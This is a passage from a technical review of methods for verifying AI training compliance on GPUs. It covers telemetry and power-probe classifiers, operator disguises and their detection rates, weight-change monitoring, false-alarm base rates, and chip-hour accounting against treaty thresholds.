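They divided the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculated 166 figures for each. These include averages, variation, how strongly a reading repeats after a given delay, and how quickly memory use levels off.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the figures, learned from a different random sample of labelled examples, and the forest combines the trees' votes. The forest was 98.2% accurate at telling training from everything else, compared with 89.8% for a simpler method that gives each figure a fixed weight. Combinations of readings therefore seem to provide more information than the readings do separately.

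The 98.2% accuracy is for the whole collection of runs, using 30-second windows. The forest detected 98.9% of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which would mean many false alarms across a large data centre. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows, at 98.15%. No run appeared in both the training and test data, but the forest could have learned from other runs that used the same disguise.

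The method also worked on unfamiliar chips. Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. It scored 100% on eight models and over 99% on the B200. But when they trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A verifier would therefore need to train it on examples from a variety of hardware.

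### Five rounds of disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises aimed at their classifier's current weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of those disguises. The twenty families of disguise fall into six categories: changing how busy the chip appears, using less memory, imitating other work, mixing training with inference, spreading training over several chips, and exploiting knowledge of the classifier.

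A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads did badly against many of these disguises and missed one completely. After retraining, it detected every disguise included in its training data. A real operator might use a disguise that wasn't included, so it is more informative to leave each family of disguises out of the training data in turn and test the classifier on that family.

In that test, the classifier detected an average of 95.2% of training across the eighteen families designed without knowledge of how it works. Including the other two families lowered the average to 92.2%. Disguises that used several chips were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips.

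Five families had detection rates below 90%:

| Category of disguise | Detection rate when new to the classifier |
|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears (two families) | 59% and 80% |
| Mixing training with inference | 87% |
| Using knowledge of the classifier, training all the weights | 87% |
| Using knowledge of the classifier, with LoRA | 43% |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only a small set of added weights, so its updates are much smaller.

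The averages give every family equal weight, but an operator would choose whichever disguise worked best. For an operator with a copy of the classifier, the relevant figure is therefore the worst result, 43%, rather than the 92% average. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario. Disguises of this kind escaped the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time, and detection improved only after they retrained it on related examples. For an operator without a copy, the worst result was 59%.

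It isn't clear that the energy argument explains these results. In the version of the classifier intended for real use, one forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest uses only patterns over time, not levels such as average power, so that an operator can't evade it by imitating another chip's power level. Rahman and Tajdari did add measures based on total energy after the third round. They expect energy to matter more as operators learn to defeat other measures, but they call this speculation.

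None of the inference runs in the tests represented a server handling requests from many users at once, a common job for data-centre chips and a likely source of false alarms. All the disguises used PyTorch, and an operator who wrote custom GPU programs might hide training better. The results also assume that the operator can't falsify the readings.

### The update as a dip in the current

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip and at a much higher rate. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one H200 and recorded its signal about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. The coil is a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire as the current changes.

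The experiment used seventeen open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, each recorded ten times. Adding 250 recordings of non-AI work and an idle chip brought the total to 930 ordinary recordings. Another 680 recordings covered training under four disguises.

Their coil responds only to changes in the current and filters out those slower than 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure total power. The classifier uses 30 figures that describe the signal's frequencies and how its fluctuations grow and shrink over time, and it ignores the signal's overall strength. The method therefore doesn't rely on the energy argument.

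The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Labelling everything as training would have scored 55%. Such a fast probe wasn't necessary, since accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples a second. Nearly all the signal from AI work is below 20,000 cycles a second.

They found that the weight update distinguished training most clearly. The signal becomes quieter during the update, as expected when the chip is waiting for memory, and a larger share of it is at low frequencies.

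The experiment may have made training easier to recognise than it would be elsewhere. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but in a large run with updates 16 to 20 seconds apart, most five-second recordings would contain none. The larger models also can't have kept all of the standard 16 bytes per weight in HBM, because 14 billion weights would need 224 GB and the H200 has only 141 GB. Their updates may have looked different from those in a large training run.

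The inference recordings covered only prompt reading, in batches the same size as those used in training. This made part of the test harder, because prompt reading involves the same forward pass as training. But it also meant the classifier was never trained on text generation.

### A rule for finding short dips

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and then trained the classifier on three at a time to see whether it would detect the fourth. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals across the seventeen models.

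| Disguise | Detection after training on ordinary work only | Detection after also training on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Chunked updates | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the dip rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect because the update took up only about 1% of each recording. The classifier's figures describe the whole five seconds, so such a short event barely affected them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update directly. It calculates

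dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of signal strength) / (median signal strength)

Dip depth is near zero for a steady signal and close to that for forward and backward passes, but the typical depth in recordings of diluted LoRA was 0.68. The signal is also weak when the chip is idle, but it is then mostly above 10 kHz, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below that frequency. If the dip is deep enough and meets this requirement, the rule changes the recording's label from inference to training.

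The minimum depth was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on how they had trained the classifier. They set it just high enough that the rule didn't relabel any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, so it couldn't add false alarms on those recordings. When they set the minimum with one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule did add some false alarms.

The rule might need adjusting for large training runs. In the earlier example of eight H100s, an update lasts about 10 milliseconds. If the signal fell by 68% for that long, the 20-millisecond average would fall by only 34%, enough to exceed only the lowest of the three minimum depths used. A shorter averaging period could solve this, but it might also pick up more harmless dips.

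Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%, compared with ordinary training of all the weights, on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At the upper end, the same amount of training would take more than three times as long. Even the smallest reduction exceeds the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a government could accept. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four strategies and don't present them as a thorough search for the best one, so a determined operator might find one that slows training less.

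### How the two channels compare

Gargiulo and Kulp misquote one figure when they compare their results with Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study. They give the study's average accuracy on unseen disguises, including those that exploit knowledge of the classifier, as 98.2%. The correct figure is 92.2%, and 98.2% is the accuracy on the whole collection. They quote the result for the hardest disguise correctly.

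| | Telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nine | One |
| Sampling rate | Once a second | About 10 million times a second |
| Hardware in the tests | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips in a server | One H200 |
| Detection of the hardest new disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with the dip rule |
| Source of the readings | The operator's machine | The verifier's probe |

The overall accuracies of 98.2% and 97% aren't directly comparable, because the telemetry study had two classes instead of three and included disguised training in its total. The results for the hardest disguises are more useful, but they don't clearly favour the probe. Without the dip rule, the probe did only somewhat better than telemetry, and its test was easier because Gargiulo and Kulp, unlike Rahman and Tajdari, didn't use knowledge of the classifier to build their hardest disguise.

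The dip rule made the large difference, and it needs readings every few milliseconds, which the probe can provide and NVML's one-second average can't. But the four disguises were not designed to defeat the dip rule. In the telemetry study, disguises designed against a particular version of the classifier often escaped it at first, so the 98% result may not last once someone tries to beat the rule.

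Telemetry is much easier to deploy than the probe, since every chip already produces the readings. The probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, but the operator can't change the probe's readings without changing what the chip does.

A meter outside the chip can also reveal activity that telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the disguises, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts because its main processor was working hard to hide the training. The plug measured that processor's power use, which NVML doesn't report.

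### Learning the declared work instead

A later experiment casts doubt on how well the probe's classifier works outside the original tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings and reached 90.8% accuracy, down from the original 97%. Kimpson used fewer figures and a lower sampling rate, which may explain some of the gap, but Gargiulo and Kulp had lost only one or two percentage points when sampling at similar rates.

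Kimpson then tested the rebuilt classifiers on new recordings of a small model with 168 million weights, made with the same type of chip and probe. The version trained on disguises labelled all of the prompt reading as training. The version trained only on ordinary work mislabelled 2.4% of it, but completely missed one of three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference. Neither version labelled text generation as training. These results suggest that teaching a classifier to recognise disguises can make it mislabel legitimate work that resembles them.

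As an alternative, Kimpson taught a detector only what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else. This approach needs no examples of AI training or of attempts to disguise it. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But more than eight of those hours were idle, and only about half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate for a busy server is still very uncertain. Kimpson didn't test diluted LoRA or disguises designed against this detector.

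The method also depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. With references from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The tests covered one small model generating text, reading prompts or sitting idle. A commercial server with many models would need far more recordings, and Kimpson didn't test the method on that variety.

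An alarm from this detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In one run, the chip went through all the steps of training but discarded every update, and the detector flagged every window. The verifier would need other evidence to show that the weights had changed.

### Farther from the chip

If the verifier can't attach a probe to every chip, it could put a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the rhythm of the training steps changes a single A100's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. The swings are much larger in a big training run, because thousands of chips stop computing at the same time to exchange gradients. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) describes a real run that trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model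 on eight servers. Power fell across all the servers at several points in the cycle, including when the chips wrote updated weights to memory.

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings a second. They have not yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre, and they devised the model of how inference draws power themselves.

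The detector responds to any steady cycle of the right speed, whether or not it comes from training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers dedicated to reading prompts, or those processing large batches of requests, could produce a similar rhythm. The A100's power management also creates a regular fluctuation that repeats every two to three seconds.

Honest operators may also remove the rhythm, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips filler calculations when their power would otherwise drop. On a large training cluster, the software completely removed the pulses that training caused and slowed the work by less than 3%. Because the filler runs on the GPUs themselves, it might also hide the brief dip that a probe on a single chip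 would look for.

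## Weight changes without training, and training with little weight change

Even a monitor that recorded every change to a chip's weights would misclassify some ordinary work. Weights can change many times a day on a chip that is never used for training, and a training step can leave 99% of the stored weights unchanged. Operators would do both to save money and time even if no one were monitoring them.

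### Models that take turns on a chip

Inference servers have usually kept one model in memory for hours. But many models receive few requests, and a chip reserved for one of them sits idle most of the day, so some cloud companies now let several models take turns on the same chips. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Alibaba Cloud. In a test of several months, the system cut the number of NVIDIA H20 chips needed from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has deployed the system's core technologies in its commercial service.

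Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, give an idea of how often the weights might change. Their design keeps an idle model's weights in the host computer's memory and returns them to HBM about 4 seconds after the model is called, compared with more than four minutes for a fresh start. They replayed a week of requests to 1,100 H20 chips, assuming that a model was removed from its chips after 60 seconds without a request. On average, each chip's usual model had to be reloaded about 99 times a day, or 194 times with a 30-second limit.

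If another model used the chip in every gap, 194 returns would mean 388 loads a day, or one every 3.7 minutes. The large-batch training run described earlier updated its weights every 70 to 100 seconds, only two to three times as often. Real servers would probably swap models less often, because many gaps are too short to be worth filling.

A write counter would record each model load as a complete overwrite, much like a weight update. Hashes would distinguish the two because the same few models are loaded repeatedly. If the software lays out a model in memory the same way each time, its hashes will match those from earlier loads, whereas training almost never returns to exactly the same weights. The monitor would therefore have to keep hashes from earlier in the day, not only from the last snapshot.

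Some models don't fit in HBM, so the server streams their weights layer by layer from the host's memory into a buffer in HBM, as *ZeRO-Infinity* does during training. On NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the link between the main processor and the GPU carries 900 GB a second in both directions combined, according to NVIDIA's *Reducing High-Bandwidth Memory Bottlenecks in JAX-Based LLM Training with Host Offloading*. At half that speed, for one direction, the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model could arrive in about 0.3 seconds. The buffer's contents would change constantly, but the same layers would appear in the same order on every pass. During training, each layer would be slightly different after an update.

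Converting a model to another number format also replaces all its stored bytes. Converting 8 billion weights from 16-bit to 8-bit requires reading 16 GB and writing 8 GB, and none of the old block hashes would match, although the model behaves almost as before. This normally happens once, when the server loads the model, so a monitor that flags training only after a second change would not flag it.

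### Adapters, in use and in training

LoRA makes the weights a poor guide in both directions. It leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Leaving out a constant factor, the model then uses

W + B × A

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, a common setting, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold only 131,072 weights. Llama 3 8B has seven large matrices of various shapes in each of its 32 layers. Rank-16 additions to all of these matrices, together called an adapter, contain about 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model.

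| | Training all the weights | Training the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | 8 billion | 42 million |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state | 128 GB | 16.7 GB, including 16 GB of fixed weights |
| Bytes written at each update | 112 GB | 0.59 GB |

The adapter's 16-bit weights fill about 40 blocks of 2 MB, while the fixed weights fill about 7,600. An H100 could move all the data for the update in about 0.35 milliseconds. This helps explain why diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise for both classifiers described earlier to detect.

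Compared with full training, LoRA reduces the number of bytes written by a factor of about 190 but reduces computation by only about a third. The backward pass still carries gradients through the fixed layers and skips only the multiplication that would compute the fixed weights' gradients. Legal thresholds count operations, so a LoRA run can register as nearly as large as full training while changing very little memory.

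LoRA also weakens two checks from earlier sections. A check that the declared model's weights haven't changed would pass, because LoRA doesn't change them. The memory challenge left 20 GB of an H100 free, enough for full training of at most 1.25 billion weights. But LoRA training of an 8-billion-weight model needs 16.7 GB plus activations, and less if it shares the declared model's weights.

A company can serve many customers with one model by giving each a trained adapter, which is about 84 MB in this example. Copying an adapter into HBM over a 64 GB/s link takes just over a millisecond, so a busy server could switch adapters thousands of times a day. A monitor would record repeated changes to a small region of memory, as it would during LoRA training. However, a server that only switches adapters writes no gradients or optimizer state, and the same adapter values reappear when a customer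 returns.

Some servers instead add B × A to the main weights before they start, which saves a little computation on every pass. Switching customers then rewrites all the large matrices, which a monitor could mistake for a full update.

### Generating text for a trainer elsewhere

Reinforcement learning is the most difficult case. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often generate the attempts, called rollouts, on one group of chips, and compute gradients and update the weights on another. After each update, the trainer sends the new weights to the rollout chips.

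A rollout chip runs only inference, but its weights change throughout the run. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sent about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines on 24 GPUs after every step, and each transfer took 15 to 18 seconds. Other papers report faster transfers. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for models with up to a trillion weights, and *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.335 seconds for a 30-billion-weight model.

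Rollout chips often stop generating while the new weights overwrite the old ones, but *WeightBridge* (2026) also describes an asynchronous mode in which they keep working during the transfer. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that replacing the weights mid-generation without clearing the KV cache made the work up to four times as fast. A monitor therefore can't rely on a pause or an emptied cache to show when new weights arrive.

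The pattern in memory matches what a monitor would look for in training, except that there are no gradients or optimizer state. A large region that the chip reads on every pass receives new values at fairly regular intervals, and each version differs only slightly from the last. The new weights also arrive over the network, and a monitor might be able to record that. With *fabric-lib*, the trainer writes them directly into the rollout chips' memory without involving software on the receiving side, so page marks set beside the processor cores could miss these writes.

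Comparing hashes won't always show that the two groups of chips belong to the same run. Training chips commonly keep weights in 16 bits while rollout chips use 8 bits to save memory, and Xiao and colleagues convert the weights during the transfer. The same version of the model then has different bytes, and so different hashes, on the two groups.

One chip can also do both kinds of inference, serving customers and generating rollouts for training. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, replayed a day of real traffic and found that chips serving customers used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Their system puts a rollout model on the same chips as a customer-facing one. The customer-facing model's weights stay fixed while the rollout model's weights change after every training step, so a single label for the whole chip would be misleading.

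Whether an alarm on a rollout chip is false depends on how the rule defines training. The MIRI draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, and rollout chips are essential to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that generating rollouts took more than 70% of the total time in their tests. A rule covering only chips that compute gradients would exclude this stage, the longest of the run. Extending the rule to every chip whose weights change would include it, but would also include servers that only swap models.

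### Updates that change few stored weights

Several teams have measured how much of a model changes at each step of reinforcement learning, because sending only the changes would save a lot of network traffic. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the 16-bit weights of five models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, before and after each of 400 updates. On average, about 99% of the weights kept exactly the same value, and the figure never fell below 98%.

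The cause is rounding, as in the earlier example of a weight moving from 0.5000 to 0.4998. About 99% of the gradients were not zero, so nearly every weight received an update. But a 16-bit BF16 weight w changes only if the update exceeds roughly |w|/256, and Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so it would take around 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value.

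Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of the number format on a 30-billion-weight model:

| Format | Weights that changed at one update |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than BF16) | 2.4% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The BF16 result hardly varied across five versions of reinforcement learning, and at least 98% of the values stayed the same in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NeMo-DCR* that 0.6 to 1.2% of the values changed in six other models learning software engineering. These teams used different models and software, so the result is well established for reinforcement learning. Other kinds of training usually use higher learning rates, which would change more weights per update. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made their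 reinforcement learning unstable, so developers have a practical reason to keep rates low enough that few weights change.

How much this matters depends on how the monitor measures change. If the trainer sends every weight, a write counter registers a full overwrite, even though 99% of the writes leave the value unchanged. But *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several systems that send only the changed values, and Jiang and colleagues write these directly over the old ones. For an 8-billion-weight model with 1% of its weights changing, the trainer would send 160 MB of new values instead of 16 GB. GPUs write to memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, or 16 weights, so evenly scattered changes would touch about 15% of the blocks, and a counter of total bytes would record a much smaller update than a full overwrite.

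Such sparse updates would hardly affect detection by page marks or block hashes. About 10,000 weights would change in each 2 MB block, and even a 4 KB page would have about 20 changes. Hu and colleagues found at least one change in more than 94% of the model's weight arrays at each update. Comparing a small sample of individual weights would be much less reliable. A monitor that checked 100 random weights would miss such an update 37% of the time.

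The changes also add up. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that one long run of reinforcement learning left only 36% of a model's 1.5 billion weights unchanged. The paper warns against ignoring all changes below a fixed size, because the smallest possible change in BF16 depends on the size of the weight. A monitor that compares snapshots should therefore compare the exact bits.

On a chip that runs the optimizer, the 32-bit copy of the weights is a much better place to look, since nearly all of it changes at every update. Rollout chips don't have this copy, and not every trainer keeps it in HBM.

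### Updates that come seldom or happen elsewhere

A developer who lacks the memory for a large batch's activations can use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into smaller pieces. The chip runs the forward and backward passes on each piece in turn, adds up the gradients, and updates the weights only after the last piece. If each of 32 pieces takes two seconds, the weights stay unchanged for more than a minute. The chip still writes to the gradients after every piece, so a monitor that could find them wouldn't have to wait for the weight update.

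The published classifiers handled gradient accumulation well, but only within limits. Gargiulo and Kulp included it in their ordinary training recordings and chose the number of micro-batches so that a full cycle fitted into five seconds. Rahman and Tajdari treated it as a possible disguise, and their classifier detected every case without having trained on examples of it. The classifier probably picked up the forward and backward passes, which continue between updates.

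If the optimizer state is moved to the host's memory, only the new 16-bit weights reach HBM. In reinforcement learning, about 99% of those values would match the old ones. The chip's HBM would then look much like a rollout chip's, with weights that change slightly at regular intervals and no optimizer state.

Traffic from the chip to the host could distinguish a training chip from a rollout chip. A training chip has to send its gradients to the host, which takes 16 GB per update for an 8-billion-weight model in 16 bits, while a rollout chip mainly sends text. But a large volume of outgoing data doesn't prove training, because a server may also move its KV cache to the host.

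Training can also move other kinds of data over the host link. When NVIDIA trained the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on 128 GPUs, moving 145 GiB of activations to host memory and back made training 57% faster than recomputing them did. The guide that reports this result also points developers to tools for moving weights and optimizer state. As host links get faster, monitoring HBM alone will reveal less of what a chip is doing.

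### Models that learn while in use

Some recent models change their own weights while answering a request. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3 billion weights. As it reads a long text, it predicts each next token, and after about every thousand tokens it takes a gradient step to improve its predictions. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates, all in one type of layer in the last quarter of the network. The model starts each new text from its original weights.

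The model compresses much of the text into its weights to avoid keeping all of it in a growing KV cache. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast on an H100 as a model that used a full cache.

This fits the description of training at the start of this subject, because it includes a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. Yet the model that remains after the conversation is no better than it was before. A monitor could correctly detect the gradient steps, but a report that the operator was developing a stronger model would be false.

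Other designs are even harder to classify. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adapts a model to the prompt by writing new weights, which it computes with a single formula from intermediate results of the forward pass. Tandon and colleagues point out that linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size store, can also be derived as a form of learning during use. Some models already combine linear attention layers with ordinary ones. The numbers in the store can be considered weights or a kind of cache, depending partly on how the designer describes them.

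In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a model make a lasting change to itself without gradients. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the 27-billion-weight model studied its own failures on mathematics problems, found an internal pattern linked to answers that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken it. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, adds that larger models were better at repairing damaged versions of themselves. A single edit of this kind would look to a monitor like a slightly different model being loaded.

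A rule that defined training by its use of gradients would cover Tandon and colleagues' temporary updates but miss Fan's permanent edit, while a rule about lasting changes would cover the edit and miss the updates. Lasting changes seem closer to what the MIRI draft is meant to prevent, but to apply the second rule, a verifier would have to know which weights the operator keeps after the conversation ends.

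Two observations would sort most of these workloads: whether earlier weights come back, and whether the chip holds gradients.

| Work | What changes in HBM | Do earlier values return? | Gradients in HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping models | All the weights | Yes | No |
| Streaming weights for inference | A buffer | Yes, on every pass | No |
| Switching adapters | A small region, or all the large matrices if merged | Yes | No |
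| Converting number formats | All the weights, once | No | No |
| Generating rollouts | All the weights or scattered values, at every update | No | No |
| LoRA training | A small region, at every update | No | Yes, for the adapter |
| Training with updates on the host | The 16-bit weights, at every update | No | Yes |
| Learning from a text by gradient steps | Some layers | Yes, with the next text | Yes |

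Nobody has shown that a monitor can reliably find gradients in a working chip's memory, where PyTorch often reuses their space.

### Why most alarms could be false

If training is rare, most alarms can be false even when the error rate is low. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Its alarms were correct 97.4% of the time, but 62% of the runs in their collection were training.

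Now suppose that only 1% of the windows a verifier examines contain training. Of 10,000 windows, 100 contain training and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about 25%, are correct. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of windows with training,

share of alarms that are correct = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

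| Windows that contain training | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If a site had 10,000 chips, each checked in consecutive 30-second windows, and 1% of the windows contained training, the classifier would raise about 870,000 false alarms a day. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%. The classifier gives each window a probability of training, so the verifier could lower the false-alarm rate by requiring a higher probability for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

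Watching a chip for longer helps a great deal if the errors are independent. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of training, which start at 1 to 99, by 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. The probability of training is 25% after one alarm, 91% after two in a row, and 99.7% after three. Requiring three alarms in a row would still detect about 97% of training runs in their first three windows.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a chip often does the same kind of work for hours. If an inference server's work resembles training in the first window, it will probably still do so in the third. Suppose that 1% of non-training workloads always trigger an alarm, and that the remaining false alarms occur at random. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 3.06%, but after three alarms in a row the probability of training is now only 49%. Further windows remove only the random false alarms,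 so the probability can never rise much above 50%.

The published tests suggest that some errors recur. One version of Kimpson's rebuilt classifier labelled all of a small model's prompt reading as training, and adding more windows would not have corrected that. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test servers with many users, which could also cause repeated errors. Their 30-second windows started every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings and were not independent evidence.

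If the classifier misses a LoRA run in one window, it may miss it in all the others, so a long period without alarms is weaker evidence that no training took place than the number of windows suggests.

Nobody has measured these error rates for a monitor that watches the weights themselves, but its mistakes would probably recur too. A rollout chip gets new weights after every training step, and a server that swaps models loads new weights all day. A different kind of measurement would help more than repeating the same one. The verifier could also investigate a recurring alarm once and then exempt that workload, which would remove many false alarms with little effort. But the exemption would also cover any training that produced the same readings.

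## From one chip's reading to a finding about a large training run

Even a correct alarm shows only that one chip is training, which is usually legal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the EU's extra duties begin at 10^25 training operations and that California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26. One H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach the EU threshold. To show that a run has passed such a threshold, a verifier has to combine readings from hundreds or thousands of chips.

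### Why a large run looks small from one chip

Operators split a large model across many chips, so each chip holds about as many weights as it would in a small run. In the earlier examples, each chip updated one billion weights when eight H100s trained an 8-billion-weight model, and about 800 million when 512 H100s trained a 405-billion-weight model. The larger run updated its weights less often, but the operator controls the time between updates. A weight monitor on a single chip would therefore reveal little about the size of the run.

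Small training jobs are also common, because researchers test ideas and customers fine-tune models. A company with 10,000 H100s could have all of them training at once, in 1,250 separate jobs of eight chips each. At 40% of full speed, each job would take about 99 years to reach 10^25 operations. The detector would correctly report training on every chip, even though no run would come near the threshold.

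### Linking chips that belong to one run

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips share their gradients before each update, so they all update at nearly the same moment. A verifier could use this timing to group chips by training job. If one job takes 2.00 seconds per step and an unrelated job takes 2.01, their updates will drift half a step apart over 100 steps. A few minutes of readings would be enough to distinguish the two jobs, provided the monitors' clocks agree closely.

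Nobody appears to have grouped chips by their weight updates, but *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system for finding faults in training clusters, groups them by network traffic. It uses records from network switches that show when each transfer took place, between which GPUs, and how much data it carried. The system puts two GPUs in the same group whenever they exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because the switches can't detect traffic inside a server. From one minute of records, it sorted 2,880 GPUs into 19 training jobs, and the people running those jobs confirmed the result. In a job with 1,024 GPUs, it also used the burst of gradient traffic at the end of each training step to reconstruct the timing of the steps to within 0.3%.

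These users had no reason to hide anything, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an operator who did. A single transfer is enough to join two groups, so a little stray traffic could merge unrelated jobs. Inference servers that share a large model also exchange data, so the verifier would need another reading, such as weight changes, to tell which groups were training.

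A run can also stop and continue later on different chips. Stored hashes of the weights could show that the two parts belong to the same run if the memory layout stayed the same.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

In compute accounting, the operator has to explain what the chips were doing, so the verifier doesn't have to find the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of all the work done in a data centre. The verifier checks the entries, for example by repeating parts of the work, and then asks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a formula for the time that a declared job explains:

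chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. The verifier assumes a high value because otherwise an operator could claim that a job ran slowly, run it quickly, and use the time saved for something else.

Suppose an honest operator has 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and the limit for any single run is 10^25 operations. At full speed, each chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour.

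| Work | Chip-hours really used | Real utilization | Utilization the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 training runs of 2 × 10^23 operations each | 5.0 million | 40% | 50% | 4.0 million |
| Inference, 1.15 × 10^25 operations in total | 16.0 million | 20% | 25% | 12.8 million |
| None (chips switched off) | 3.0 million | – | – | 3.0 million |
| Total | 24.0 million | | | 19.8 million |

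This leaves 4.2 million chip-hours unexplained. At 50% utilization, they would be enough for a hidden run of about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the limit, so the operator passes.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the verifier assumed 30% for inference instead of 25%, the unexplained time would rise to 6.3 million chip-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the same honest operator would fail. Such errors are likely, because utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The verifier could reduce them by using figures from similar jobs, or by helping the operator run more efficiently.

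The verifier also has to consider the size of the declared runs. If the operator had declared one run of 7.2 × 10^24 operations instead of 36 small ones, it could have secretly used the same 4.2 million chip-hours to extend that run to almost 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

Lower limits leave much less room for error. At 50% utilization, a run of 10^24 operations, where the MIRI draft treaty's ban begins, takes 560,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for 97.7% of the total chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that takes thousands of chips several months, partly because smaller violations are hard to distinguish from errors in the estimates.

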